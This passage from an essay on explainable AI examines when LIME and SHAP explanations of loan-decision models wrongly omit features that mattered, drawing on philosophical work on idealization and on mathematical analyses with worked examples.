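| A debt of $40,000, where the model penalizes any debt above $20,000 | Every altered copy had a debt above $20,000 | Yes |
| A claim to be self-employed, where the filter flags people with exactly one of two features | Its effects in the two halves of the sample cancelled out | Yes |

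Leaving out the account correctly flags it as unimportant. Leaving out the debt is a case of focusing, because LIME looked only at small changes. Leaving out the claim of self-employment is an error, because the straight-line fit failed to detect the feature's effect. A defence that covers the first two omissions as different kinds of idealization gives the reader no way to recognise the third as an error.

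Physicists don't face this problem with the gas law, because they can write down what they left out. The van der Waals equation puts two of the missing effects back:

(P + a·n²/V²)(V − n·b) = nRT

Here a measures how strongly the molecules attract one another, and b measures the room they take up. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law again, so anyone who compares the equations can see which effects the simpler one ignores. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa, two philosophers who have written about idealization, make a stronger point with the virial equation, which physicists derive from statistical mechanics:

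PV/(nRT) = 1 + B·(n/V) + C·(n/V)² + …

The coefficients B, C and so on describe interactions among the molecules. As the gas gets thinner, n/V shrinks and the extra terms approach zero, leaving only the ideal gas law. The derivation shows both that interactions are negligible in a thin gas and at what point they stop being negligible.

LIME has no such derivation. Its objective measures, as a single total, how far the surrogate is from the black box on the altered copies, so it doesn't show which omitted feature or interaction is responsible for the gap. It also doesn't measure how closely the surrogate would match the black box on copies the software never made.

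The two cases also differ in whether anyone chose the omission. The biologists who modelled bats chose to ignore sexual reproduction, knew that it mattered, and stated the assumption. LIME's designers chose to use weighted sums and small neighbourhoods, but nobody chose to drop this applicant's debt. The regression dropped it, and the lender may not know. If an idealization is a deliberate falsehood, LIME as a method qualifies more easily than a zero weight in one of its explanations.

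Flagging also works only if the reader recognises the falsehood. A physics student knows that molecules take up room, so she won't conclude from the ideal gas law that they don't. A loan applicant has no such knowledge about the lender's model. When her account isn't on the chart, she has no reason to suspect a simplification, and the natural conclusion is that the account didn't count. Experiments would have to show whether people actually draw that conclusion.

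Fleisher defends LIME's focus on small changes by arguing that applicants are more likely to make small changes than large ones. He concludes that it is more useful to tell someone that a slightly higher income would have got her the loan than to describe a drastic change to her existing loans. This works for an applicant near the threshold, but the applicant with $40,000 of debt is far from it, and an explanation limited to a narrow neighbourhood leaves out the one fact that would help her.

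Fleisher's own account of what lenders owe people is more demanding. He says that if a lender tells an applicant her income was too low, her income must actually have driven the decision; otherwise the lender has failed to respect her right to an explanation. A chart can give a significant degree of understanding and still not meet this requirement.

### Sullivan's framework

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood in itself is not the problem. She begins *SIDEs* (2024), whose title stands for separating idealizations from deceptive explanations, by comparing the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the Dutch health institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. This shortcut put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms and was later dropped. Both models contain deliberate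 falsehoods, so something else must separate the good one from the bad one. The nitrogen case is also worryingly similar to a loan chart, because the simplification changed which cause got the blame.

Sullivan proposes evaluating idealizations in four steps. She calls it "idealization failure" when a method falls short at any step or when the steps don't fit together.

Evaluating an explanation starts with its purpose, which might be to help someone understand a model, expose bias, win a user's trust, or provide recourse (advice on how to reverse a decision). These purposes can conflict. If a model relied most heavily on an applicant's sex, useful advice would leave sex out because she can't act on it, but an explanation of the decision should include it as the main reason. Sullivan accepts the omission as long as nobody presents the advice as an explanation of the model's decision. Recourse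 also requires some knowledge of how features affect one another in the world, as in the case of the applicant who emptied her savings to pay off her debt.

An **idealization practice** is an established way of simplifying, together with its justification. Sullivan adopts Strevens's practice, which she calls minimalist idealization. A minimalist keeps the smallest set of difference-makers that still entails the event, and distorts only what makes no difference. She chooses this practice as a working hypothesis because developers often describe their goal as finding the features that caused an output.

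This choice exposes a tension in Fleisher's defence. Strevens's practice permits flagging but forbids leaving out real difference-makers, while Potochnik's view allows leaving them out, as in the bat model. Fleisher can appeal to Potochnik to excuse LIME's narrow neighbourhoods, but then he can't assure readers that the missing features were causally unimportant, because that assurance requires holding LIME to Strevens's standard.

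The third step concerns **ideals and rules**. An ideal is a value that guides the practice, such as isolating difference-makers, and a rule makes that ideal testable. The last step is **presentation to users**. An idealization that works mathematically still fails if users mistake it for something else. Physicists know where the gas law departs from the truth, but Sullivan thinks the wider audience for AI explanations needs help seeing where a surrogate does.

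### Three rules for a legitimate omission

Sullivan proposes three tests based on minimalist idealization. In her notation, b is the black box, e is the surrogate, X is the full set of features of a case, and Iₑ is the set of features the surrogate marks as irrelevant.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Map | for all x, b(x) = e(x) | The surrogate gives the same output as the black box for every input |
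| Elimination | for all Y ⊂ Iₑ, b(X − Y) = b(X) | Removing any of the discarded features leaves the decision unchanged |
| Probability | for all x, P(rule(x)) > t | Another rule, such as map, holds with a probability above a threshold t |

The map rule is perfect fidelity, which requires the surrogate to match the black box on every input. As Sullivan notes, the rule ignores which features the surrogate uses, so on real applications it would accept a surrogate that relies on the debt collector's letter instead of the past default. The rule is also too strict for LIME, which isn't meant to match the black box everywhere. Physicists don't reject the ideal gas law because it fails at high pressure. A fairer rule would test the surrogate only in its own neighbourhood, provided the user knows where that neighbourhood ends.

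*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) relaxes the rule differently. It borrows a standard from constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory need only be consistent with everything people have observed and doesn't have to be true about what they can't observe. Under this standard, a surrogate must match the black box on every available observation, but isn't guaranteed to match it on new cases. This is stricter than ordinary practice, which allows some error on known cases. It still wouldn't catch the problem with the letter, because the letter and the default occur together in every application the lender has seen.

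Elimination most closely matches the claim that LIME drops only unimportant features. It also handles two cases that simpler tests in the previous section could not, because it checks the discarded features singly and in every combination. An explanation of the fraud filter fails if it discards both features, since removing either one changes the result. A chart that lists six of the ten minor marks and discards four also fails, because removing any two gets the applicant her loan. The shortest lists that pass contain nine of the ten marks, which is more than many readers will want and more than LIME would show if K were six.

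Suppose each feature has two possible values, removing a feature means switching it to the other value, and the symbol ⊂ is read as including the whole discarded set. Then an explanation passes the elimination rule exactly when the features it lists guarantee the decision, whatever values the others take. Lists that pass and can't be made any shorter are the sufficient reasons from the previous section. The rule is weaker for numerical features because it doesn't specify a reference value, so two people could apply it to the same chart and get different verdicts.

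An explanation that lists every feature automatically passes the elimination rule because it discards nothing, so the rule is useful only when combined with the minimalist's demand for brevity. This matters for SHAP, which doesn't limit the length of its list. Checking every subset of features also takes a lot of computation, and Sullivan points out that each decision needs its own test.

Passing doesn't make an explanation useful for every purpose either, as in the OR rule example, where the lender mentioned only the debt. Sullivan's first step handles this case well. The explanation may adequately answer why the model denied the applicant, but it is a poor guide to what she should do next.

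The probability rule is for people who can tolerate some errors. An engineer looking for bugs may be satisfied if a chart is right about most decisions. Sullivan doubts that the rule suits an applicant, who wants the actual reason for her denial rather than the most probable one.

### How strong is the verdict against LIME and SHAP?

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP are subject to idealization failure, but her evidence is uneven. The conclusion is secure under the map rule, because researchers have found that neither method matches black boxes perfectly. She thinks even a probability of 0.8 may be too low for a causal standard.

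Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested the rule for elimination. She relied on indirect evidence, mainly work in which researchers built models that caused LIME and SHAP to hide the most important feature. That work shows that someone can deceive users on purpose, which is reason enough for a regulator to be careful. It doesn't show how often the methods drop something important when nobody is trying to deceive users. Sullivan writes cautiously of risks, and says that the methods "may likely distort more than just the non-difference-makers".

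The verdict also depends on her working hypothesis, since a method that fails as a minimalist idealization might succeed as another kind. She suggests one in which developers could use LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods, which search for small changes that would reverse a decision, as a set of partial models. Chemists similarly describe molecules with both valence bond and molecular orbital models, although the two make incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other misses.

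This works only if the methods fail in different ways. For someone who has both of the fraud filter's features, the equally weighted linear fit gives each feature a weight of zero. The Shapley values, measured against a person with neither feature, are also zero, because adding a feature raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. Both results misleadingly suggest that neither feature mattered. A counterfactual search would immediately show that changing either feature reverses the result.

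Sullivan also points out that nobody has a rule for weighing conflicting models and that several explanations at once can overwhelm a reader, so she thinks the approach may suit only engineers and auditors. She considers whether surrogates belong to a new practice of their own, since scientists usually idealize to reach general patterns, whereas LIME distorts a general pattern to describe one case. But she warns against declaring success by inventing a practice to fit the method, because someone would have to justify that practice.

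Fleisher can accept most of this. He claims only that no objection in principle shows surrogates to be worthless, and he concedes that successful uses "may (or may not) be relatively rare at the moment". He also acknowledges that different methods often disagree about which features mattered. In a 2023 talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, he called disagreement one of the biggest problems for the field. His position is compatible with Sullivan's, because surrogates could be legitimate idealizations even if LIME and SHAP often fail to be.

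### Páez and toy surrogates

Another defence does without the claim that surrogates isolate the true causes. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares the simplest surrogates to the toy models that scientists use for teaching and exploration. His toy surrogates are short lists of rules, small decision trees and simple linear models that describe how a black box behaves across all cases. He argues that they are valuable because of what people can do with them. Someone understands a model if she can use it, predict what it would do in other circumstances, and work out how to change its output.

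Páez denies that toy surrogates are idealizations in Strevens's sense. Strevens's account requires a single correct answer about what made a difference, but the methods that build simple models typically produce many that are equally accurate and use different features. Computer scientists call this the Rashomon effect. Páez concludes that there is no known ground truth against which to judge a surrogate.

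That conclusion goes too far when the question is which inputs a model responds to. A surrogate that uses the letter and one that uses the default may be equally accurate, but changing one field at a time will show which of the two the black box uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the situation more exactly, treating explanations as surrogates that answer a chosen set of causal questions and noting that incompatible explanations can fit equally well when the answers to those questions don't distinguish them. The remedy is to ask more questions, if the black box's owner allows it. Páez is right about some cases, though. Under the OR rule, each feature alone is a sufficient reason for the denial, so no experiment will show that one of them is the real reason.

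His examples support him less than they seem to, because two of them are not surrogates. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, which used only age and previous failures to appear in court and did about as well as random forests trained on 64 features. Another is a list of rules for predicting strokes, which Rudin helped to develop. Researchers trained both on data about people rather than on a black box's outputs. These two examples show that simple models can sometimes replace complicated ones, which is what Rudin recommends. A third example, a decision tree extracted from a random forest for predicting diabetes, is a surrogate, but it performed worse than the forest.

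Páez doesn't extend this defence to LIME or SHAP used alone. He argues that local methods can show users which features were relevant to a prediction but not why, and that people need some understanding of the whole model before they can reason about a single decision. He also says that toy surrogates must approximate the black box reasonably well and that user studies must show that people understand them. In *Axe the X in XAI* he adds that a surrogate should be "causal enough", and that how much causal detail this requires depends on the context.

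### Can developers check what matters?

In 2024 the philosophers Inkeri Koskinen and Uwe Peters debated whether science can rely on opaque AI. Koskinen holds that scientists have to trust one another's work, and that this trust is rational only if someone can take informed responsibility for that work. When an opaque model has classified a large dataset, nobody can explain the criteria it used, either overall or for a particular case. She thinks explanation methods don't help, because they don't give other researchers what they need to judge whether a result is valid.

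Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that this standard would rule out human scientists too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on a scan, describe her training and cite her record, but she can't observe every process in her brain that led to the diagnosis. If her account is good enough, a black box with a known record and a chart of influential features might be too.

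The comparison shows that trust doesn't require complete transparency, but not that the chart is right. An explanation of the black box is easier to check than one from the neuroradiologist, because anyone with access can run the black box again with one input changed. Peters relies on this when he rejects the idea that developers don't know which features are causally relevant. He lists several checks they can make, which differ in what they can establish.

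Some tests check whether explanations are stable or agree with each other. Developers can apply LIME to different models trained on the same data, add noise to the inputs, or see whether LIME and SHAP highlight similar features. Disagreement is a useful warning, but methods with similar designs can make the same mistake, so agreement is weaker evidence.

Other checks involve intervention. Developers can mask the highlighted features and see whether performance drops, make small changes to those features and watch the output, or build counterfactual cases. These tests of causal relevance counter Koskinen's claim that checking is impossible even in theory. But masking the highlighted features tests only the features the chart kept, not the ones elimination would remove. A developer could confirm that every bar on a chart stands for a real cause and still miss a larger cause that has no bar.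 Counterfactual cases could reveal it if someone thinks to vary the features the chart leaves out.

Peters says that explanations must be "sufficiently faithful" to the black box. He says that developers and scientists will have to settle what that means for each use, and that it might include passing an evaluation like Sullivan's, which neither LIME nor SHAP passed. This standard lets him defend the use of surrogates in general without claiming that current methods are good enough.

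### What kind of understanding?

More recent defences tend to claim less for surrogates. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) grant that explanations may not replicate a model's exact reasoning. They argue that explanations can still improve clinicians' functional understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions, though they aren't a "silver bullet". The claim about accuracy needs experimental support. The claim about functional understanding is plausible, but if such understanding means knowing how a system responds to its inputs, wrongly omitting a feature damages it too.

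*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) recommends treating the output of explanation methods as causal explanations rather than reasons. When people explain a decision by giving reasons, they assume that whoever made it had recognisable concerns and beliefs, and black-box models don't meet that condition. Calling the output reasons could therefore lead users to expect too much of it and rely on it too heavily. For example, a denied applicant might take a long bar for debt on a surrogate's chart as a considered judgement that she can't afford the loan. Treating the chart as a causal explanation avoids that confusion. It also makes the accuracy of the causal claim more important, because the chart conveys nothing else.

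*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Objectual understanding is a grasp of a subject or system as a whole, and the paper allows that surrogates can provide it in a weak sense. Explanatory understanding is a grasp of why something happened. On stricter accounts, it requires knowing how the output actually came about, whereas a surrogate may show only how it could have. For example, an applicant who learns that high debt tends to raise the denial score has learned something about the lender's model, but she still doesn't know whether she was denied because of her own debt.

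Testing can narrow that gap. *Put it to the Test* (2025) argues that explanation methods can contribute to scientific understanding when researchers make their outputs testable and use them in a larger investigation. On this view, a LIME chart is a hypothesis about the black box. If the chart leaves out the fact that an applicant's account is new, the hypothesis is that this made no difference. The lender can test it by rerunning her application with an older account, both with everything else unchanged and with changes to the other features the chart omits.

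## When does LIME drop a feature that mattered?

Rerunning the black box would reveal a wrongly omitted feature, but few lenders will do that for every chart, so it helps to know when such omissions are likely. Mathematicians have partly answered this by applying LIME to black boxes simple enough to analyse on paper.

LIME can give a feature that the black box uses a weight of zero, or one small enough to drop it from the list of features it reports. For features the black box doesn't use, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the standard version for tables gives a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that LIME's explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees that work on text.

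### Neighbourhood width

An earlier paper, Garreau and von Luxburg's *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), takes the easiest case, a black box that is itself a weighted sum. It assumes that the software draws feature values from a bell curve, divides each feature into ranges, and gives more weight to copies whose values are close to the applicant's. With enough copies, the weight on feature j settles at

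βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

Here aⱼ is the black box's own coefficient, αⱼ is the weighted share of copies that fall in the applicant's range, and θⱼ depends on where the copies are centred relative to that range. The formula is easier to read after rearrangement:

βⱼ = aⱼ × (average value inside the range − average value outside it)

The weight LIME gives a feature is proportional to the feature's coefficient, as it should be. But the bracketed term can be zero, and then LIME drops the feature however large its coefficient is.

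Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a black box that took ten features but computed 10x₁ − 10x₂, using only the first two. At a width of 1, those two features got weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their coefficients are equal in size, and the other eight got weights near zero. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's weight vanished too, while the first kept a substantial weight. Their analysis leaves out the complexity penalty, which they note would make zero weights more likely.

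The width at which a feature vanishes has an exact formula. Let x be the applicant's value, m the midpoint of her range, and μ and s the mean and standard deviation of the values that the software draws. The weight is zero when the width ν satisfies

ν² = s² · (x − m) / (m − μ)

This is possible only if the midpoint of the applicant's range lies between the mean and the applicant's value. Suppose debts average $20,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the applicant owes $25,000. If the software divides debts into four ranges with equal numbers of people, hers runs from $20,000 to about $26,700, with a midpoint near $23,400. At a kernel width of about $7,000, the copies outside her range owe as much on average as the copies inside it, so debt gets a weight of zero. At smaller kernel widths, most of the copies outside her range owe more than she does, so her debt looks low and the chart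 shows it counting in her favour.

The standard LIME software for tables measures closeness differently, by counting how many features have moved to another range. Its default width is so wide that, by the formula in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, a copy in which every feature has moved still counts about half as much as the original. With this measure, the width doesn't affect the surrogate's weights if the black box is linear. For other models, Garreau and von Luxburg show that some widths still reduce a feature's weight to zero.

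LIME can also drop features that mattered when the neighbourhood is very narrow. In theory, as shown earlier, a very narrow neighbourhood turns LIME into the but-for test, because only copies with one feature changed count. In practice, the software may not make any such copies. If an applicant has ten features with four ranges each, and the software picks every range at random, a batch of 5,000 copies contains on average 0.15 copies with at most one feature changed. Without such copies, almost all the weight falls on the original case, and a regression on one case can only return a constant, which leaves out every feature.

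Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, used LIME to explain a random forest that classified wines. At a width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a weight of zero. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For the two wines they plotted, the surrogate reproduced at most 60 percent of the variation in the black box's outputs (an R² of 0.6) at any width.

### Flat spots

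A weight that follows the slope of the black box will be zero wherever the slope is zero. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.001 × (hours − 40)² to an applicant's denial score, where hours is the number of hours worked per week. For someone who works exactly 40 hours, a small change adds almost nothing, but moving to 20 or 60 hours would add 0.40. If LIME's copies of this applicant are spread evenly around 40 hours, the straight line fitted to their scores is level, so hours get a weight of zero.

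Widening the neighbourhood doesn't help here, because the rise on one side always cancels the rise on the other. (It would help with the earlier applicant who owed $40,000, because the neighbourhood would then reach the $20,000 threshold.) Dividing hours into ranges does help, because it compares applicants who work about 40 hours with everyone else, who score worse.

But users can switch the ranges off, which brings LIME's weights close to the slope. This is a particular problem for models built from decision trees, which lenders often use. A tree's output is a set of steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge that for such models a small enough neighbourhood makes every weight zero, which is mathematically correct but useless.

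LIME is less likely to drop a feature that mattered in images, because it blanks out a whole patch instead of changing it slightly. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, the weight on a patch resembles the sum of its integrated gradients. Integrated gradients add up the model's slope at every step between a blank reference image and the real one. A patch can therefore get a large weight even if the model's output is flat at the real image, as long as the output changed somewhere along the way.

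### Features that travel together

Suppose a black box adds 0.15 for a past default and 0.10 for a debt collector's letter, and every perturbed copy has either both or neither. The surrogate can then reproduce the scores by giving 0.25 to the default, 0.25 to the letter, or any split between them. The weights total 0.25 in every case, so the lasso penalty is the same. In practice, a small accident in the data determines which feature gets the full 0.25 and which gets zero.

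If the applicant's score is 0.55 and the lender denies anyone above 0.50, removing the letter alone would lower her score to 0.45 and get her the loan. A chart that lists the default but omits the letter wrongly makes the letter look unimportant.

Standard LIME mostly avoids this problem because it changes each feature independently. Garreau and von Luxburg note that two features can be highly correlated in the training data but uncorrelated in the copies. The risk returns when someone makes the copies more realistic or fits a surrogate to real records.

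Correlation can also cause omissions through the way the model is trained, before LIME runs. A random forest typically considers only some of the features at each split, so if five fields record the same default in slightly different ways, it may use each one part of the time. Each field might then contribute only 0.05 to the prediction and be left off LIME's short list, even though the default contributes 0.25 in total.

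### Different runs, different lists

LIME makes its copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different weights. According to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Tan and colleagues identified three sources of uncertainty in LIME: the random sampling, the choice of how close the copies should be, and differences from one case to the next. Making more copies reduces only the sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many.

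Noise matters most at the cut-off. Suppose the fifth and sixth features have true weights of 0.050 and 0.045, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.005. The sixth feature will rank above the fifth in about 24 percent of runs. Two runs that each list five features will therefore differ in the last one more than a third of the time, and readers of each chart will get the impression that the missing feature didn't matter.

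Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this noise on 120 people from a US census dataset, running LIME five times per person with 5,000 copies each time. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, where 1 would mean an identical order. For SHAP it was 0.997. The top three features were usually the same in both LIME runs, so noise is unlikely to mislead a reader who looks only at the longest bars. Repeating the runs is an easy way to find out which of the shorter bars to distrust. But it can't reveal a feature that LIME drops every time, and Patel points out that a method that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable.

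### Ranges instead of numbers

Dividing a number into ranges helped with flat spots, but it hides differences within each range. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the explanation depends only on which ranges the applicant falls into. If debts of $16,000 and $24,000 are in the same range, two applicants who owe those amounts and match on every other feature get the same chart, apart from noise. An applicant whose debt is a dollar over the boundary may get a completely different chart.

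For a very wide neighbourhood, the weight reduces to a simple comparison:

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) × (average score in her range − average score overall)

where p is the number of ranges. Suppose the black box adds a little to the denial score for every dollar of debt, and the average debts in the four ranges are $2,000, $8,000, $14,000 and $32,000. The overall average is $14,000, which is also the average in the third range. Debt therefore gets a weight of zero for every applicant in that range, although each of them would score better with less of it. The weight is still proportional to the black box's coefficient, but the number that multiplies the coefficient is zero. No exotic model is needed for this, only a few people with very large debts.

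Engineers also divide numbers into ranges before the data reach an explanation method. Patel's main experiment tested the effect of this. He trained a random forest to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and then left it unchanged. Before passing each person's data to the forest, he replaced their age with the midpoint of a range. He used three, five or ten ranges, either equally wide or holding equal numbers of people, which made six conditions. With three equally wide ranges, the forest received 29.2 as the age of everyone under 41.3. He switched off LIME's own division into ranges so that the data wouldn't be divided twice.

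The forest's predictions hardly changed, with only 0.8 to 5.8 percent of people moving from one class to the other. SHAP's value for age changed by more than its run-to-run noise in all six conditions, and the median change was 2.4 to 59 times the noise. LIME's weight for age changed by more than its noise only in the two conditions with three ranges. In the coarsest equal-width condition, it changed by 3.2 times the noise.

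Monitoring LIME's fit would not have revealed this. Its median R² was 0.545 with the original ages and between 0.543 and 0.545 in every other condition. R² pools the errors from all 12 features, so one weight can change with little effect on the total.

The experiment is weaker evidence about omission than about the size of the bars. In every condition, the median overlap between the old and new top three features was complete. Age moved at least one place in LIME's ranking for 62 percent of people in the coarsest equal-width condition, which could take it off a list if it was near the cut-off. Some of this movement may be correct, because the forest was responding to different ages and its reliance on age may have changed. Patel also tested only one feature, in one dataset, with one kind of model.

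### Many small effects

A list of features can also mislead when every weight is correct. Suppose a lender adds up points for 21 possible problems in an applicant's file, with one worth 0.30 and the other twenty worth 0.05 each, and denies anyone who scores above 0.60. An applicant with all 21 problems scores 1.30. A five-feature explanation lists the large problem and four of the small ones, which together account for 0.50, and drops the other sixteen, which account for 0.80.

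| Problems removed from the file | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | deny |
| Any one of the dropped sixteen | 1.25 | deny |
| All five on the list | 0.80 | deny |
| Fourteen of the dropped sixteen | 0.60 | approve |
| All sixteen dropped problems | 0.50 | approve |

Like the ten minor marks earlier, the dropped problems look unimportant one at a time. Together they are enough for a denial, so an applicant who fixed everything on her chart would still be turned down. The five features on the list are not enough for a denial. To pass Sullivan's elimination rule, the list would need the large problem and seven small ones, eight features in all. There are 77,520 equally good ways to choose those seven, so the choice would be arbitrary.

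R² does little to reveal the omission. If each problem is present in half of the copies, independently of the others, and every copy counts equally, a feature's share of the variation is proportional to the square of its weight. The squares total 0.09 + 20 × 0.0025 = 0.14. The five listed features contribute 0.09 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.10, so R² is 0.71. That is better than the median fit in Patel's experiment, although the list leaves out 62 percent of this applicant's score. Squaring shrinks small weights relative to large ones. R² also measures variation across the copies, where the small effects tend to cancel out, but for this applicant they all push the score in the same direction.

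The lender could detect the problem by running the black box just once more, with all the omitted features reset together. This check doesn't replace the full elimination rule, because it would miss the fraud filter, where removing both features changes nothing.

### What the repaired versions fix

Researchers have proposed many changes to LIME. Four of them address problems described above, and they differ in whether their tests measure fidelity or faithfulness.

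Gaudel and colleagues propose S-LIME, which keeps the weights from collapsing to zero in narrow neighbourhoods. Ordinary LIME makes copies without regard to the neighbourhood's width and then discounts the distant ones. S-LIME makes copies only at distances that suit the width and counts them equally. It can do this because it can switch features partly off, for example by fading a patch of an image instead of blanking it out. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the weights approach the slope of the black box.

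Most of the reported gains are in fidelity. For the image classifier AlexNet, the average R² rose from 0.55 with LIME to 0.84 with S-LIME on one set of photographs, with each method at its best width. Gaudel and colleagues also tested faithfulness on models simple enough that the features they used were known. For a logistic regression trained on Compas, a dataset of criminal defendants, LIME's explanations included 52 percent of the features the model used, and S-LIME's included all of them. For a decision tree on the same data, the figures were 65 and 66 percent. The lack of real improvement there fits the theory, since following the slope more closely doesn't help where the slope is zero. S-LIME also can't handle text, because a word is either present or absent.

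They also found that the explanation usually identified the most true features at the width with the best R². This is evidence that fidelity can guide the choice of width, but it comes from simple models and doesn't show that R² can test whether a given list of features is complete.

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2023) presents LINEX, a method designed to give explanations that stay the same for similar cases. LINEX draws two samples of copies from the neighbourhood, fits a surrogate to each with a cap on the size of the weights, and adds the two surrogates to get the final explanation. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a feature gets zero weight if its effect has opposite directions in the two samples, and the smaller of its two weights if the directions match.

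LINEX did better than the competing methods in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in five. On a dataset of iris flowers, the average difference between explanations of neighbouring cases, a measure of stability, was 0.319 with LIME and 0.044 with LINEX, while the error in matching the black box, a measure of fidelity, stayed about the same. In a trial at a financial institution, experts thought that LINEX's attributions made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices, especially in their direction. This shows that the attributions usually matched the experts' view of fraud, but the model may have used different criteria.

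LINEX can make elimination less reliable, because it is designed to drop features whose effects change direction among similar cases. For the applicant who works 40 hours a week, longer hours may slightly help in one sample and slightly hurt in the other, so LINEX removes hours from the explanation. Dhurandhar and colleagues defend this as caution, because it makes little sense to tell one applicant to raise her salary and a nearly identical one to lower it. That is a good reason to leave the feature out of advice, but it may still have been causally important.

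Causality-aware LIME (CALIME) is designed to avoid unrealistic copies. Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, give the example of a 24-year-old who was denied a bank loan. LIME attributes the denial mainly to her education, partly on the basis of copies in which she is still 24 but has a doctorate. CALIME first searches the data for causal links among the features. If it finds that education depends on age, it changes education only when it changes age, and by a matching amount.

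The average R² rose from 0.489 to 0.683 on a dataset of red wines, but only from 0.657 to 0.661 on one of banknotes. Each method's R² comes from its own copies, so the two surrogates weren't scored on the same data. The other tests measured whether the copies resembled real data and whether similar cases got similar explanations. None of them checked which features the black box used, and CALIME has a built-in weakness there. If education follows from age in every copy, the fit can hardly separate their effects, which is the problem of twins again. If the bank's model does use the education field, LIME's answer may even have been right.

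Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replace the weighted sum with a decision tree, which can represent interactions such as AND, OR and XOR that a weighted sum can't. They fit an ordinary tree to the copies, turn its yes-or-no splits into gradual ones, and then adjust the whole tree to match the black box more closely.

The gains in fidelity are large but uneven. For a neural network predicting California house prices, R² rose from 0.297 with a linear surrogate to 0.960. On a housing dataset from Ames, Iowa, it fell from 0.865 to 0.713. The explanations also varied more between runs on some datasets, most of all on images of handwritten digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation could increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but an applicant who receives only one chart can't benefit from that. The main experiments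 measure fidelity and consistency but don't compare the explanations with features known to matter.

Trees are also bad at adding up many small effects. An ordinary decision tree would need more than two million end points to reproduce the lender's sum of 21 problems exactly, because every combination needs its own path. A tree short enough to read would leave out most of the small problems, just as the five-bar chart does.

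## Does a small Shapley value show that a feature can be ignored?

SHAP avoids some of the ways in which LIME loses a feature, because it has no neighbourhood width to set and no limit on the length of its list. The Shapley values it estimates are also mathematically guaranteed to be zero for a feature that does nothing, although this depends on what "does nothing" means. A value near zero doesn't guarantee that a feature does nothing, but many users read it that way and leave the feature off the chart or even drop it from the model.

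### The formula and its axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model with n features, it gives feature i the value

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. The first bracket is the weight of each set, which is the share of all n! feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one feature, and 1/3 for the pair. The value function v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the software replaces the rest. The second bracket is the change in that average when feature i gets its actual value back.

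Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- The values add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output (completeness).
- Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value (symmetry).
- If one model's output is the sum of two others', its values are the sums of theirs (linearity).
- A feature that never changes v, whichever features are already in the set, gets zero.

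A feature that changes v can still have a Shapley value of zero, because its increases and decreases can cancel, as they did in the fraud filter. The last axiom doesn't rule this out, although it seems to justify dropping features. The axiom also concerns v, which depends on how the software replaces missing features as well as on the model.

Zeros can arise even without cancellation. If the model is a weighted sum and the replacements come from the whole population, the formula reduces to

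φᵢ = aᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where aᵢ is the model's coefficient. Suppose a lender adds 0.01 to the denial score for every $1,000 of debt and denies anyone above 0.5. An applicant with a score of 0.60 owes $20,000, which happens to be the average. Her debt gets a value of zero, yet paying off $15,000 of it would lower her score to 0.45 and get her the loan. Dominik Janzing and two colleagues, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard such a zero as correct, because an average value can't explain why an output differs from the average. They are right about that question, but it isn't the one the applicant is asking.

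### Two features that always agree

The choice of replacement matters most when features are correlated. Take the past default and the debt collector's letter again, and let half of all applicants have both and half have neither. The model outputs 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, and never uses the letter. For an applicant who has both, the two main ways of removing a feature give these results:

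| | Conditional removal | Removal that breaks the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v with only the default known | 1 | 1 |
| v with only the letter known | 1 | 0.5 |
| v with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the default | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the letter | 0.25 | 0 |

The columns differ only in the third row, because conditional removal uses the letter to infer the default. The letter then raises v by 0.5 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.25, so it gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

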